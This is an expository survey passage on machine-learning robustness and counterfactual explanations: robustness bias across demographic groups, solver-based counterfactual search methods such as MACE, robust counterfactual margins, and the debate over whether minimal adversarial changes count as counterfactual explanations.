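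*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports that certified robustness varies greatly between networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Even a precise comparison of two networks may therefore be weak evidence about which design or training method is better. Testing more images doesn't remove this variation between training runs, so comparing designs or training methods requires several networks of each kind.

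### Comparing groups of people and classes of images

A classifier can be equally accurate for two groups even though one group lies closer to its decision boundary. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. They illustrate it with two classifiers that label every point correctly. A change of a fixed size can flip the first classifier's labels for 70% of one group and 30% of the other, and the second classifier's labels for 30% of each group.

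To measure the bias, Nanda and colleagues plot, for every radius τ, the share of a group that the classifier labels correctly and that lies farther than τ from the boundary. The area under this curve equals the group's average distance, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. They then calculate how much larger or smaller a group's area is relative to that of the other groups. A negative result means the group is closer to the boundary.

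Nanda and colleagues could not compute exact distances because the networks they studied were too large. They used DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack to get upper bounds, and the certified radii of smoothed classifiers as a stand-in for lower bounds.

The estimates were checked on linear classifiers, for which a formula gives the exact distance. The check covered 151 groups from five image datasets, defined by class, gender or race. Each attack matched the exact direction of bias for 125 groups (83%), and smoothing matched it for 101 (67%). Guessing would be right about half the time. DeepFool's 26 mismatches are surprising because its linear approximation is exact on a linear classifier, although small errors can reverse the direction when two groups are almost equally robust.

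On five larger networks, the two attacks agreed in 708 of 755 comparisons (94%). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both attacks follow gradients and can miss the same adversarial examples.

On UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs, the networks predicted each person's age group. By the smoothing estimate, photographs of Black people and people aged 40 to 60 tended to be less robust on every network, while those of Asian people and children up to 15 were more robust. Other age groups were more robust on some networks and less robust on others. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on both the data and the trained network. They also stress that predicting age from a face is a flawed task and that the dataset's racial categories are crude.

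Attack distances can produce an apparent bias where none exists. If the true distances in two groups both average 0.50, and the attack overshoots by 10% in one group and 30% in the other, the measured averages are 0.55 and 0.65. Different overshoots can also hide a real difference. This is a practical concern because Carlini and colleagues found that the attack's errors were concentrated on particular images. A difference between two group averages is proved only if the upper bound for one group is below the lower bound for the other.

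Bosman, Münz and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using a complete verifier. They searched for the distances of 100 training and 100 test images of each digit on three MNIST networks, and about 2% of cases ran into timeouts or memory failures. On test images, between 33 and 38 of the 45 pairs of digits had significantly different distance distributions, depending on the network, while chance alone would produce about two at their significance level. The differences between classes on these networks are therefore real and not caused by weak attacks.

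The ranking of classes by robustness also changed between networks, so one network could be more robust than another for one digit and less robust for a different digit. The distances from images of a 9 to the other labels also varied. Bosman, Münz and colleagues argue that this matters when some mistakes are more serious than others. Reading a 130 km/h sign as a stop sign is worse than reading it as 120 km/h, but the untargeted distance does not distinguish between the two mistakes.

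Making a classifier's predictions fairer can reduce the distance from inputs to its decision boundary. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) proves, for a simplified setting, that fairness constraints reduce this distance on average for the training samples. The distance also shrinks for the protected groups, and it shrinks more as the constraint becomes stricter. The paper examines the same effect for more general classifiers in experiments on UTKFace. Nanda and colleagues found that penalizing unequal robustness during training can reduce robustness bias, but the groups' distances can be equal and still small. An audit therefore has to report each group's distances as well as the difference between them.

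## Finding counterfactual explanations with the same search

Someone who gets an unfavourable decision from a classifier may want to know what would have put them on the other side of its decision boundary. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, and the bank explains that it would have granted the loan at an income of £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a nearby input that would have received a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* and argue that people should receive such explanations for automated decisions about them, whether favourable or not.

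They want the explanation to help a person understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better one next time. For example, an applicant who really earns £46,000 would learn that the bank had used the wrong income. The applicant doesn't need to understand how the model works, so the bank can keep it secret.

A single counterfactual shows only part of what a decision depends on. The same applicant might also have got the loan by asking for a smaller sum, so Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals. They also warn that a decision may depend on factors that a counterfactual leaves unchanged. For example, a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race the same doesn't rule this out.

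### The nearest counterfactual

The nearest counterfactual for an input x is the solution of this problem:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to x′ having a different label from x,

where d is a distance. A ball of radius ε around x contains an input with a different label exactly when some counterfactual lies within ε of x. The smallest such radius is therefore the smallest distance to a counterfactual. Without further constraints, and with the same norm, this distance is ε*. If the person wants one particular decision out of several, it is the targeted distance instead. Researchers disagree about whether a minimal adversarial change is also an explanation, but the same search can find both.

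Wachter and colleagues search with gradients. They minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's score for the new input and y′ is the desired score. They increase λ until the score is close enough to y′. Because this search can settle in a local minimum, they start it from several random points and keep the best result. Like an attack, the method gives an upper bound on the distance and no proof that a closer counterfactual doesn't exist.

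The distance has to compare features with different units, such as pounds and years. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of its values from their median, and add up the results. If this deviation is £10,000 for income, a rise of £15,000 adds 1.5 to the distance. This distance is an L1 norm in rescaled units. Minimizing it tends to change only a few features, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

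They show how much the distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. The data code white students as 0 and Black students as 1. For one Black student with a below-average prediction, they looked for the nearest input with an average prediction:

| Search | GPA | LSAT | Race |
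|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared L2, no constraints | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Squared L2, race must be 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Rescaled squared L2, race must be 0 or 1 | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |
| Rescaled L1, race must be 0 or 1 | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

The first counterfactual has an impossible value for race. The second has a GPA of 5.3, above the usual US maximum of 4.0, because the unscaled distance counts a one-point change in GPA the same as a one-point change in exam score. With the rescaled L1 distance, only the exam score and race change.

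The student can't act on a counterfactual that changes their race, but such a counterfactual is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. The search should therefore hold race fixed if the student wants advice, and let it vary if the student wants grounds to contest the decision.

### Constraints on the example network

A counterfactual is actionable if it changes only what the person can change, and plausible if it describes a realistic case. Imposing either requirement can change which counterfactual is nearest.

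Suppose the point (0, 0) in the example network represents a refused applicant, with label A meaning "refused" and label B meaning "granted". In L∞, the nearest counterfactuals fill the edge of the square at x1 = 0.6, so a solver could return (0.6, 0.5), and an applicant who followed this advice would change x2 by 0.5 for no benefit. In L1, the only nearest counterfactual is (0.6, 0), which leaves x2 unchanged.

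Now suppose the applicant can't change x1. With x1 = 0, the sum h1 + h2 equals |x2|, so the label changes when |x2| reaches 1.2. The nearest counterfactuals are (0, 1.2) and (0, −1.2), and the distance doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 in all three norms. Allowing x1 to fall but not rise gives the same answer, because lowering x1 makes the required change in x2 larger.

If x2 must also stay between −1 and 1, no allowed counterfactual exists. A complete verifier can prove this with one query over the whole allowed region. The applicant would then know that they could not change the decision, provided the constraints describe their situation correctly.

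Like excluding impossible inputs, adding these constraints can only raise the distance, so a lower bound on ε* from an unconstrained search remains valid.

Plausibility is harder to express than actionability, because each feature can be within its normal range while the combination is absurd, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a constraint that excludes rare combinations by accepting a counterfactual only where the estimated density of real cases with the desired label exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold gives more typical counterfactuals, but they may be farther from the original input.

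### Writing the problem as a formula

MACE, short for Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations, finds the nearest counterfactual by binary search. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, built it on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. At each distance threshold δ, MACE gives the solver three requirements at once. For the example network with the L1 norm and a fixed x1, they would be:

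- **Model:** either x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and h1 = x1 + x2, or x1 + x2 < 0 and h1 = 0. A similar condition defines h2, and 1.2 − h1 − h2 ≤ 0 requires label B.
- **Distance:** |x1| + |x2| ≤ δ.
- **Constraints:** x1 = 0.

The solver either returns a counterfactual, meaning values that satisfy all the constraints, or reports that none exists. A decision tree is simpler to encode because each path from the root to a leaf is a list of conditions. MACE needs no gradients, so it also works for random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees.

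MACE scales distances to lie between 0 and 1 and bisects this interval. If the solver finishes every query, MACE, like any bisection, returns a counterfactual whose distance is within the chosen precision of the smallest allowed distance, and proves a lower bound on that smallest distance. The published algorithm doesn't check that an allowed counterfactual exists within distance 1, so if none exists, it has no counterfactual to return.

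The distance can combine different types of feature. MACE divides a change in a numerical or ordered feature, such as stage of education, by the feature's range. It counts any change in a categorical feature, such as occupation, as 1. The distance can then be the L1 or L∞ norm of these changes, the number of changed features (L0), or a weighted combination of these measures.

Suppose a counterfactual changes three of an applicant's four features. Income rises by £15,000 in a range of £100,000, education rises by one level in a range of four, and occupation changes. The scaled changes are 0.15, 0.25, 1 and 0, and their average, the scaled L1 distance, is 0.35. Occupation contributes most of this distance because changing jobs counts as much as a £100,000 rise in income. These two changes may differ greatly in difficulty for the applicant, so the nearest counterfactual isn't necessarily the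 easiest to achieve.

### How MACE compared with earlier methods

Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on three datasets: Adult (census records), Credit (loan defaults) and COMPAS (criminal defendants). For each combination of model, dataset and distance, they explained 500 unfavourable predictions. They compared MACE with three earlier methods:

- Minimum Observable returns the closest person in the dataset who has a different prediction.
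- Feature Tweaking adjusts inputs to tree-based models.
- Actionable Recourse solves a mixed-integer program for linear models.

Coverage is the share of people for whom a method returns a counterfactual with valid feature types and ranges. It was 100% for MACE and Minimum Observable. Feature Tweaking never produced a valid counterfactual until Karimi and colleagues modified it, and even then its coverage on Adult was 0%. Actionable Recourse reached 100% on Credit and COMPAS but 18% on Adult in L1. Its software did not fully support features with several categories, so the low figure isn't evidence that mixed-integer programming can't handle them.

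MACE also found closer counterfactuals. The following figures are average reductions in L1 distance, for people to whom both methods gave an answer:

| Model | MACE compared with | Adult | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Minimum Observable | 81% | 96% | 5% |
| Random forest | Minimum Observable | 82% | 97% | 6% |
| Logistic regression | Minimum Observable | 93% | 82% | 6% |
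| Logistic regression | Actionable Recourse | 5% | 42% | 10% |
| Neural network | Minimum Observable | 93% | 96% | 3% |

Minimum Observable is easy to beat on distance because it can return only people who are already in the data. On COMPAS, which has five features, such a person is usually close by. Its answers are at least real cases, whereas MACE's constraints on types and ranges can still allow unrealistic combinations of feature values. The largest reduction in distance against Actionable Recourse, 91% on Adult in L∞, is based on only two people.

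The search precision had a large effect on the Credit dataset results. For decision trees, MACE's L1 distances averaged 34% of Minimum Observable's at a precision of 0.001 and 4% at 0.00001. The coarser search's guarantee still held, but many of its counterfactuals were several times farther away than necessary because the true minimum distances were so small.

Karimi and colleagues point out that a very fine search may show that a difference of a few dollars in a bank account would reverse a decision. An applicant might find this explanation hard to trust, but the bank would learn from it that its model is fragile.

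MACE's main weakness was its running time. With the L1 distance and the finer precision, it averaged 9 to 20 seconds for decision trees and 20 to 90 seconds for random forests, while the earlier methods took less than 14 seconds. For a neural network with only 20 hidden neurons, it averaged 257 seconds on COMPAS, 4,736 on Credit and 44,470 on Adult. The last of these is more than twelve hours per person, although the paper's discussion gives three hours as the upper end for neural networks.

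### Fixing age and asking for alternatives

Many of the counterfactuals for the random forest on Adult changed the person's age, and some made the person younger. Karimi and colleagues searched again for the people affected, this time with age fixed:

| Distance | Nearest counterfactual changed age | Average increase in distance with age fixed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| L1 | 20.4% | 100.3% |
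| L∞ | 84.4% | 32.8% |

They take this as a sign that the forest's predictions depend strongly on age. The L1 result is better evidence for this than the 84.4% for L∞. Once one feature has changed, others can change by up to the same amount without increasing the L∞ distance, as on the edge of the square in the example network, so a solver may change age without needing to.

MACE can also produce several counterfactuals for one person. After each search, it adds the condition that the next answer must differ from all earlier ones in at least one feature. Karimi and colleagues illustrate this with a borrower called John, whom a model expects to default. His latest bill is $370 and his latest payment $40, and he has some university education. The search suggests three alternatives:

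- a bill of $368 and a payment of $1,448
- no bill and a payment of $1,241
- no bill, a payment of $390 and a graduate degree

The model also uses John's largest payment in the last six months, which was $60. If the first alternative leaves this feature unchanged, it describes an impossible customer, whose latest payment exceeds his largest payment in the last six months. One more inequality would rule this out, but someone has to specify it. Karimi and colleagues leave such relationships between features to future work.

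### Faster searches for neural networks

MACE is slow on neural networks because its general-purpose solver has to choose between the two phases of each ReLU. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, speed this up with techniques from neural network verification. They compute bounds on every hidden unit with the triangle relaxation and use these bounds in the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues.

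One version, MIP-EXP, doubles a small starting radius until it finds a counterfactual and then bisects, which keeps the limits tight. The solver can also ignore the inner ball that earlier queries have shown to contain no counterfactual. A second version, MIP-OBJ, minimises the distance directly in one run, but its limits are looser. A third version keeps MACE's solver and uses the limits only to remove ReLUs whose phase can't change.

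On networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons, all three versions were much faster than MACE and found counterfactuals at similar distances. Mohammadi and colleagues also compared MIP-OBJ with DiCE, a gradient-based method that isn't guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual. MIP-OBJ was faster, found closer counterfactuals, and returned one for everybody, while DiCE failed for two of 500 people on Adult.

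When Mohammadi and colleagues added layers to networks trained on COMPAS, average coverage fell to 99.1% for MIP-OBJ and 93.7% for MIP-EXP, compared with 96.4% for DiCE. In theory, both mixed-integer methods always find a counterfactual if one exists. They attribute the missed cases to rounding errors in the solver, which can also make the reported distances too large.

A search that misses existing counterfactuals can also report a false lower bound, which running both versions may expose.

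To generate several counterfactuals, Mohammadi and colleagues require each new one to lie at least a set distance from the earlier ones. This is stricter than MACE's condition, which a change of one dollar could satisfy.

### Which features a decision depends on

Verifiers can also explain a decision without proposing a new input. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* uses them to find a set of features such that changing all the others, by up to a fixed radius, can't alter the label. The basic method goes through the features one at a time, letting each vary together with those already proved harmless. If the verifier proves robustness, the new feature is harmless too. If it finds a counterexample, the feature becomes part of the explanation.

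In the example network at radius 0.7, changing x2 alone raises h1 + h2 to at most 0.7, which is below 1.2, so x2 cannot change the label by itself. When x1 may vary too, the point (0.7, 0) is a counterexample, so the explanation is x1 alone. The explanation stays the same for every radius from 0.6 up to 1.2, where x2 can also change the label by itself.

Timeouts make this method much less informative on large networks, because it has to add every undecided feature to the explanation. On image classifiers with about 230,000 ReLUs and a limit of 60 seconds per query, it ran for hours on each image and found no counterexamples. The paper's algorithm, FaVeX, puts undecided features in a separate group and lets them vary in later queries as well, which enlarges the region where the verifier can find counterexamples.

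For one MNIST digit, the pixels with confirmed counterexamples formed a small pattern that suggested a recognisable change to the digit. Earlier methods could compute explanations with no superfluous features only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. FaVeX doesn't achieve this for the large networks either, because some of its undecided pixels may be harmless.

### When similar people get different advice

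Artelt and colleagues worry that two similar people may get very different counterfactuals, which could be unfair if one is much harder to follow. They note that counterfactuals found with the L1 norm can change entirely different features for neighbouring inputs.

The example network shows this if the distance weights changes to x1 by 1 and changes to x2 by 0.9. An applicant at (0, 0.53) can reach a counterfactual by raising x1 by 0.6, a distance of 0.6, or x2 by 0.67, a distance of 0.603. The nearest counterfactual therefore changes only x1. For an applicant at (0, 0.54), the distances are 0.6 and 0.594, so the nearest counterfactual changes only x2. The two options are almost equally distant for both applicants, but the applicants get completely different advice. Offering both options would solve the problem here.

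Artelt and colleagues measure instability by how far the counterfactual moves when noise is added to the input. For a linear classifier in L2 with d features and standard normal noise, they prove that the expected squared movement is d − 1. This overstates the problem, because the counterfactual moves mainly with the input, and the recommended change is always perpendicular to the boundary. They also report evidence that plausible counterfactuals are more stable than the closest ones.

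### Counterfactuals with a safety margin

A nearest counterfactual lies at the boundary, so a person who follows the advice but falls slightly short may get the same decision again. The earlier binary search on the example network returned (0.609375, 0), and an applicant who reached only (0.59, 0) would still get a refusal.

A counterfactual c has a margin of r if every input within distance r of c also gets the new label. Its distance from the original input x is then at least ε* + r. To prove this, let D be the distance from x to c:

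1. D must be greater than r. Otherwise x would lie within r of c and would have the new label, but it has the old one.
2. Move from c in a straight line towards x and stop after a distance r. This point has the new label because it is within r of c.
3. The point is D − r away from x. No input closer than ε* has a new label, so D − r ≥ ε*, which gives D ≥ ε* + r.

In the example network, the point (0.7, 0) attains this bound for r = 0.1. Its distance from (0, 0) is 0.7 = 0.6 + 0.1, and every input within 0.1 of it has x1 ≥ 0.6 and therefore label B.

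A margin of r can also add more than r to the distance. Suppose the applicant can't deliberately change x1, but both features may drift by up to 0.1. Without a margin, the nearest counterfactual is (0, 1.2). With the margin, the counterfactual must keep label B even if both features fall by 0.1. This requires x2 = 1.4, so a margin of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the distance.

Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, compute the nearest counterfactual with a given margin. Their method alternates between two optimisation problems. One proposes the nearest point that keeps the new label under a short list of shifts, and the other looks for a shift within the margin that breaks the proposal. On the example network with a margin of 0.1, it would run as follows:

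1. With no shifts on the list, the first problem proposes (0.6, 0).
2. The second problem finds the shift (−0.1, 0), which leads to (0.5, 0) and label A. The method adds this shift to the list.
3. The first problem now proposes (0.7, 0), the nearest point that has label B both before and after the shift.
4. The second problem finds no shift that restores label A, so the method stops.

Maragno and colleagues prove that the method stops after finitely many rounds for the neural networks and tree-based models they study, up to a small tolerance in the model's score. If the region is an L∞ ball, the person gets a range for each feature, such as a salary between $50,000 and $54,200, and can choose any combination of values within the ranges. The method varies only numerical features and keeps categorical ones fixed.

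They tested it on 20 inputs per dataset, with features scaled from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.05 in L∞ and a limit of 1,000 seconds. The times below are averages for the searches that finished:

| Model | Banknotes (4 features) | Diabetes (8 features) | Ionosphere (34 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 50 hidden neurons | 1.4 s | 1.8 s | 19 s, 1 unfinished |
| Neural network, 100 hidden neurons | 1.8 s | 5.9 s | 290 s, 10 unfinished |
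| Gradient boosting, 100 trees | 274 s, 4 unfinished | 20 unfinished | 537 s, 17 unfinished |

The first problem causes most of the delay, because every new shift adds another copy of the model to it. When time runs out, the method can still return its earlier proposals with the margin each achieved. For the ten unfinished searches on the larger neural network, the average margin was 0.000, so those proposals offered almost no protection.

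Maragno and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier gradient-based method by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, using ten inputs for each of four neural networks. With an L2 margin of 0.2, the earlier method achieved the full margin for 0% to 40% of inputs, depending on the network, and the new one for 80% to 100%.

A margin around the counterfactual may not protect the applicant if the bank retrains its model. Suppose the bank grants a loan when x2 ≥ 1, and an applicant at (30, 0) receives the counterfactual (30, 1.1), which has a margin of 0.1. If retraining changes the rule to x2 ≥ 1 + 0.01·x1, the applicant needs an x2 of at least 1.3, so the bank will refuse them again even if they follow the advice exactly.

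## Whether minimal adversarial changes are counterfactual explanations

A bank might send an applicant an input found by counterfactual search as an explanation, while an engineer might report the same input as a fault in the classifier. Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are different things or the same thing used for different purposes.

### One problem with two names

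With the same norm and no further constraints, the minimal adversarial change and the nearest counterfactual are solutions to the same optimisation problem. That problem involves only a classifier, an input and a distance, so its solution doesn't depend on why someone wants it. If each is defined only by that solution, the two are identical. Wachter and colleagues accept this conclusion and call an adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name", provided the distance function is right.

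Wachter and colleagues point out that most attacks spread small changes over many features, whereas a useful explanation changes only a few. Adversarial images also seem to lie slightly outside the set of real images, so they don't describe a situation that could have occurred. Wachter and colleagues think counterfactuals can't reliably explain decisions about images until researchers can better characterise which images are realistic.

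Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two problems are formally equivalent, but argue that neither qualification accounts for the difference in usefulness. They cite an attack by Su and colleagues that often changed the label by altering a single pixel. No change could involve fewer features, yet it explains nothing. They also point out that adversarial images can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera, so such images are possible in the real world.

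Their own answer is that the features must mean something to the person reading the explanation. An applicant understands a change in income, but the redness of one pixel doesn't help anyone understand why a picture was labelled "building". The features don't have to be good reasons for the decision. For example, a counterfactual that changes a job applicant's race explains the decision and also gives grounds to disregard it.

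Browne and Swift suggest stating counterfactuals for images in terms of a network's internal units, if those units match human concepts. In their invented example, a picture labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They saw an obstacle in 2020 because some units respond to unrelated things, such as one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

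*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) reports that standard gradient searches for image counterfactuals tend to produce adversarial examples with imperceptible changes. Its remedy still resembles an attack, but it moves the image's representation along a low-dimensional surface instead of changing pixels freely. This gives some support to Wachter and colleagues' view that a counterfactual should be realistic. It also gives some support to Browne and Swift's view, because a direction along such a surface is more likely to correspond to something a person can name.

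### A classifier that makes no mistakes

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are not the same kind of object just because the same mathematical problem describes both. An image classifier that is always right would still have counterfactuals. For example, the nearest counterfactual to a picture of a 3 might be a picture of a 9 that looks much like it. But the classifier would have no adversarial examples, because nobody could fool it.

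His definitions follow from this case:

- An alternative to x is any input with a different predicted label.
- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An adversarial input is an alternative within a chosen distance of x whose predicted label is also wrong.

A counterfactual explanation then presents a counterfactual in a way that a person can understand. Under these definitions, the classifier may label a counterfactual correctly, and an adversarial input need not be the nearest alternative. An input can be both if it is the nearest alternative and the classifier mislabels it.

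Freiesleben illustrates the difference with a refused loan applicant. A counterfactual explanation might be that the bank would have accepted her if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. An attack might be to claim on the form that she has two more pets than she does. The bank probably doesn't check the number of pets and would grant the loan even though nothing about her had changed.

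He also explains why the same search tends to find mistakes in images but not in loan data. The training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images from different classes are usually far apart. The nearest input with another label therefore probably lies where the classifier has seen no examples and is unreliable. Tables of personal data have fewer features with simpler relationships, and a counterfactual that changes only one or two features often preserves those relationships.

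He considers the requirement to be nearest a smaller difference. An attack can succeed with a larger change than necessary, and attackers may prefer one because it is more likely to fool other models. But an explanation with unnecessary changes can mislead. If a loan application would succeed with a higher salary alone, an explanation that also changes the applicant's gender wrongly suggests that gender mattered.

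### Replies to Freiesleben

Someone who holds that minimal adversarial changes and counterfactual explanations are the same thing could reply that the perfect classifier has no adversarial examples only because Freiesleben compares predictions with true labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define an adversarial change as the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction, and by that definition the perfect classifier has adversarial examples too. But then an image that has been changed into a 9 and correctly recognised as one counts as adversarial, which defeats the purpose of the term for anyone looking for mistakes.

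True labels are also hard to define for many of the decisions that people want explained. Browne and Swift argue that when a bank uses a prediction to decide who gets a loan, there is no independent fact to check the decision against. If so, the bank's classifier can't be wrong, and the invented pets are not an adversarial input by Freiesleben's definition. Freiesleben could answer that the true label is whether the applicant would repay, but the bank never observes this for people it refuses.

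His loan example also combines two kinds of error, a false entry on the form and a misclassification. If the applicant lies about her salary instead of her pets, the classifier may label the form correctly, because a person with that salary would repay. The bank still makes a bad loan, because the entry is false.

In L∞, a nearest counterfactual can contain unnecessary changes, as (0.6, 0.5) does in the example network. This can't happen in L1 or L2, because undoing an unnecessary change would give a closer counterfactual. When no input attains the infimum ε*, no counterfactual exists even though alternatives do, contrary to Freiesleben's statement that a counterfactual exists whenever any alternative does.

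The terminology is unsettled. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) explicitly depart from Freiesleben and distinguish adversarial examples by the size of the change. They start a gradient search for a counterfactual and treat an intermediate result as an adversarial example if no feature has changed by more than a chosen limit.

Freiesleben's objection shows that "adversarial change" and "counterfactual explanation" don't always mean the same thing. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that the smallest input change to alter the predicted label is a counterfactual, whether or not the new label is wrong. Whether the new label is wrong depends on the true label, which doesn't appear in the optimisation problem.

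### What ε* measures

A verifier compares only predicted labels, so the nearest input that the classifier gives a new and wrong label may be farther away than ε*.

Suppose that the correct label in the example network is B wherever x1 is at least 0.5, and A everywhere else. From the original input (0, 0), three L∞ distances then matter:

| Nearest input of each kind | Network's label | Correct label | Distance |
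|---|---|---|---|
| Label unchanged but wrong, such as (0.5, 0) | A | B | 0.5 |
| Label changed, such as (0.6, 0) | B | B | 0.6 |
| Label changed and wrong, just to the left of (0.5, 0.7) | B | A | 0.7 |

The binary search converges on 0.6, where the network correctly changes its prediction. The nearest adversarial input in Freiesleben's sense is 0.7 away. A verifier correctly returns "robust" at radius 0.55, although the ball contains inputs, such as (0.52, 0), for which the network's prediction should have changed but didn't.

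An adversarial input changes the label to a wrong one, so the lower end of the bracket is also a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial input. The upper end can serve as an upper bound on that distance only if someone judges the stored input's new label to be wrong. If the network labels the original input correctly and the true label stays the same throughout a ball slightly larger than ε*, the nearest label change and the nearest adversarial input are at the same distance. It is usually safe to assume that the true label stays the same for an image and a tiny radius, but a loan applicant who earns €5,000 more may really have become a better risk. If the network mislabels the original input, the nearest label change may correct the mistake.

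### Counterexamples that a person would accept

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often a verifier's counterexample has a label that a person would consider reasonable. They ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 random images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because a person couldn't inspect thousands of counterexamples, the researchers used other networks as judges, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label normally counted as reasonable if about 30% of the judges gave it to the altered image.

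| Network | Radius | Counterexamples | New label judged reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.03 | 695 | 6.9% |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.05 | 881 | 5.6% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.03 | 340 | 8.8% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.05 | 584 | 5.7% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.03 | 313 | 5.1% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.05 | 507 | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, "base" | 0.03 | 615 | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, "deep" | 0.03 | 691 | 2.6% |
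| CIFAR-10, "wide" | 0.03 | 925 | 4.9% |

Afzal and colleagues report overall rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these match only the rates for the first network on each dataset. Across all counterexamples, the rates are 5.7% and 3.4%.

On balance, the judges were too strict. Afzal and colleagues checked the counterexamples for the first MNIST network at radius 0.03 by eye. They rejected 13 of the 48 labels that the judges had accepted, and accepted 44 of the 647 that the judges had rejected. That makes 79 reasonable labels out of 695, or 11.4%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The same check on the first CIFAR-10 network found 35 reasonable labels out of 615, or 5.7%.

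They then changed the query so that the verifier accepted any label the judges gave to the original image. If the judges thought an image could be a 1 or a 7, only a counterexample with some other label counted. With the same MNIST network and radius, the share of counterexamples with a reasonable label fell to 3.2%. The number of images proven robust rose only from 294 to 307, so most images whose first counterexample was reasonable also had an unreasonable one in the same ball.

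So for these networks, a counterexample is usually a real mistake. But the verifier returned any counterexample in the ball, not necessarily the nearest, and the nearest may be reasonable more often. For all three MNIST networks, the share of reasonable counterexamples was higher at the smaller radius, perhaps because images that resemble two digits tend to be close to the decision boundary. A binary search for the distance to a mistake could use the modified query at every radius, although its answer would then depend on the judges.

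### When explanation methods and attacks agree

Regardless of the definitions, programs for finding minimal adversarial changes and programs for finding counterfactual explanations may return different inputs because they approximate the minimum in different ways. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares methods of both kinds, starting with a linear score f(x) = w·x + b and L2 distance.

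Wachter and colleagues' method, as Pawelczyk and colleagues write it, minimises (f(x′) − s)² + λ‖x′ − x‖², where s is the desired score. The solution is

δ = (s − f(x)) w / (λ + ‖w‖²).

DeepFool's change is −f(x) w / ‖w‖², which moves x exactly to the boundary. With s = 0, the explanation method's change has the same direction but stops short by a fraction λ/(λ + ‖w‖²) of the distance, so the two changes agree in the limit as λ goes to zero. In Wachter and colleagues' original formula, the weight multiplies the score term and increases during the search, which has the same effect as decreasing λ.

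For the linear classifier with weights (3, −1) and score 2, DeepFool's change is (−0.6, 0.2). At λ = 10, the explanation method goes only halfway, to (−0.3, 0.1), and the label stays the same. At λ = 1, it covers 10/11 of the distance. Pawelczyk and colleagues say the two changes are equal when λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), which is 10/9 here. But at that value the explanation method leaves a score of 0.2, so the methods don't agree. The error comes from a factor of 1/λ missing from their proof, and it doesn't affect their conclusion that the methods can be made to agree.

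In the linear case, the Carlini-Wagner attack also moves the input along w, by a multiple c that the user sets. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the attack matches the explanation method when c = (s − f(x))/‖w‖² and the explanation method reaches its target. With s = 0, a larger c gives the same result, because the attack's loss is zero once the input reaches the boundary.

They also prove upper bounds on how far apart the results can be. No pair of results violated the bounds in tests on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets, but this is weak evidence of similarity because the bounds can be very loose. In the example with λ = 1, the explanation and DeepFool's result are 0.057 apart, while the bound is about 5.7. As λ goes to zero, the true difference disappears but the bound grows without limit.

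The direct comparison of results is more informative. Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the features by how much each method changed them and computed the correlation between rankings. For their neural networks, the averages were:

| Explanation method | Attack | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | Carlini-Wagner | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Wachter and colleagues | DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 |
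| Wachter and colleagues | NAE | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE | Carlini-Wagner | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| C-CHVAE | DeepFool | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| C-CHVAE | NAE | 1.00 | 0.98 |

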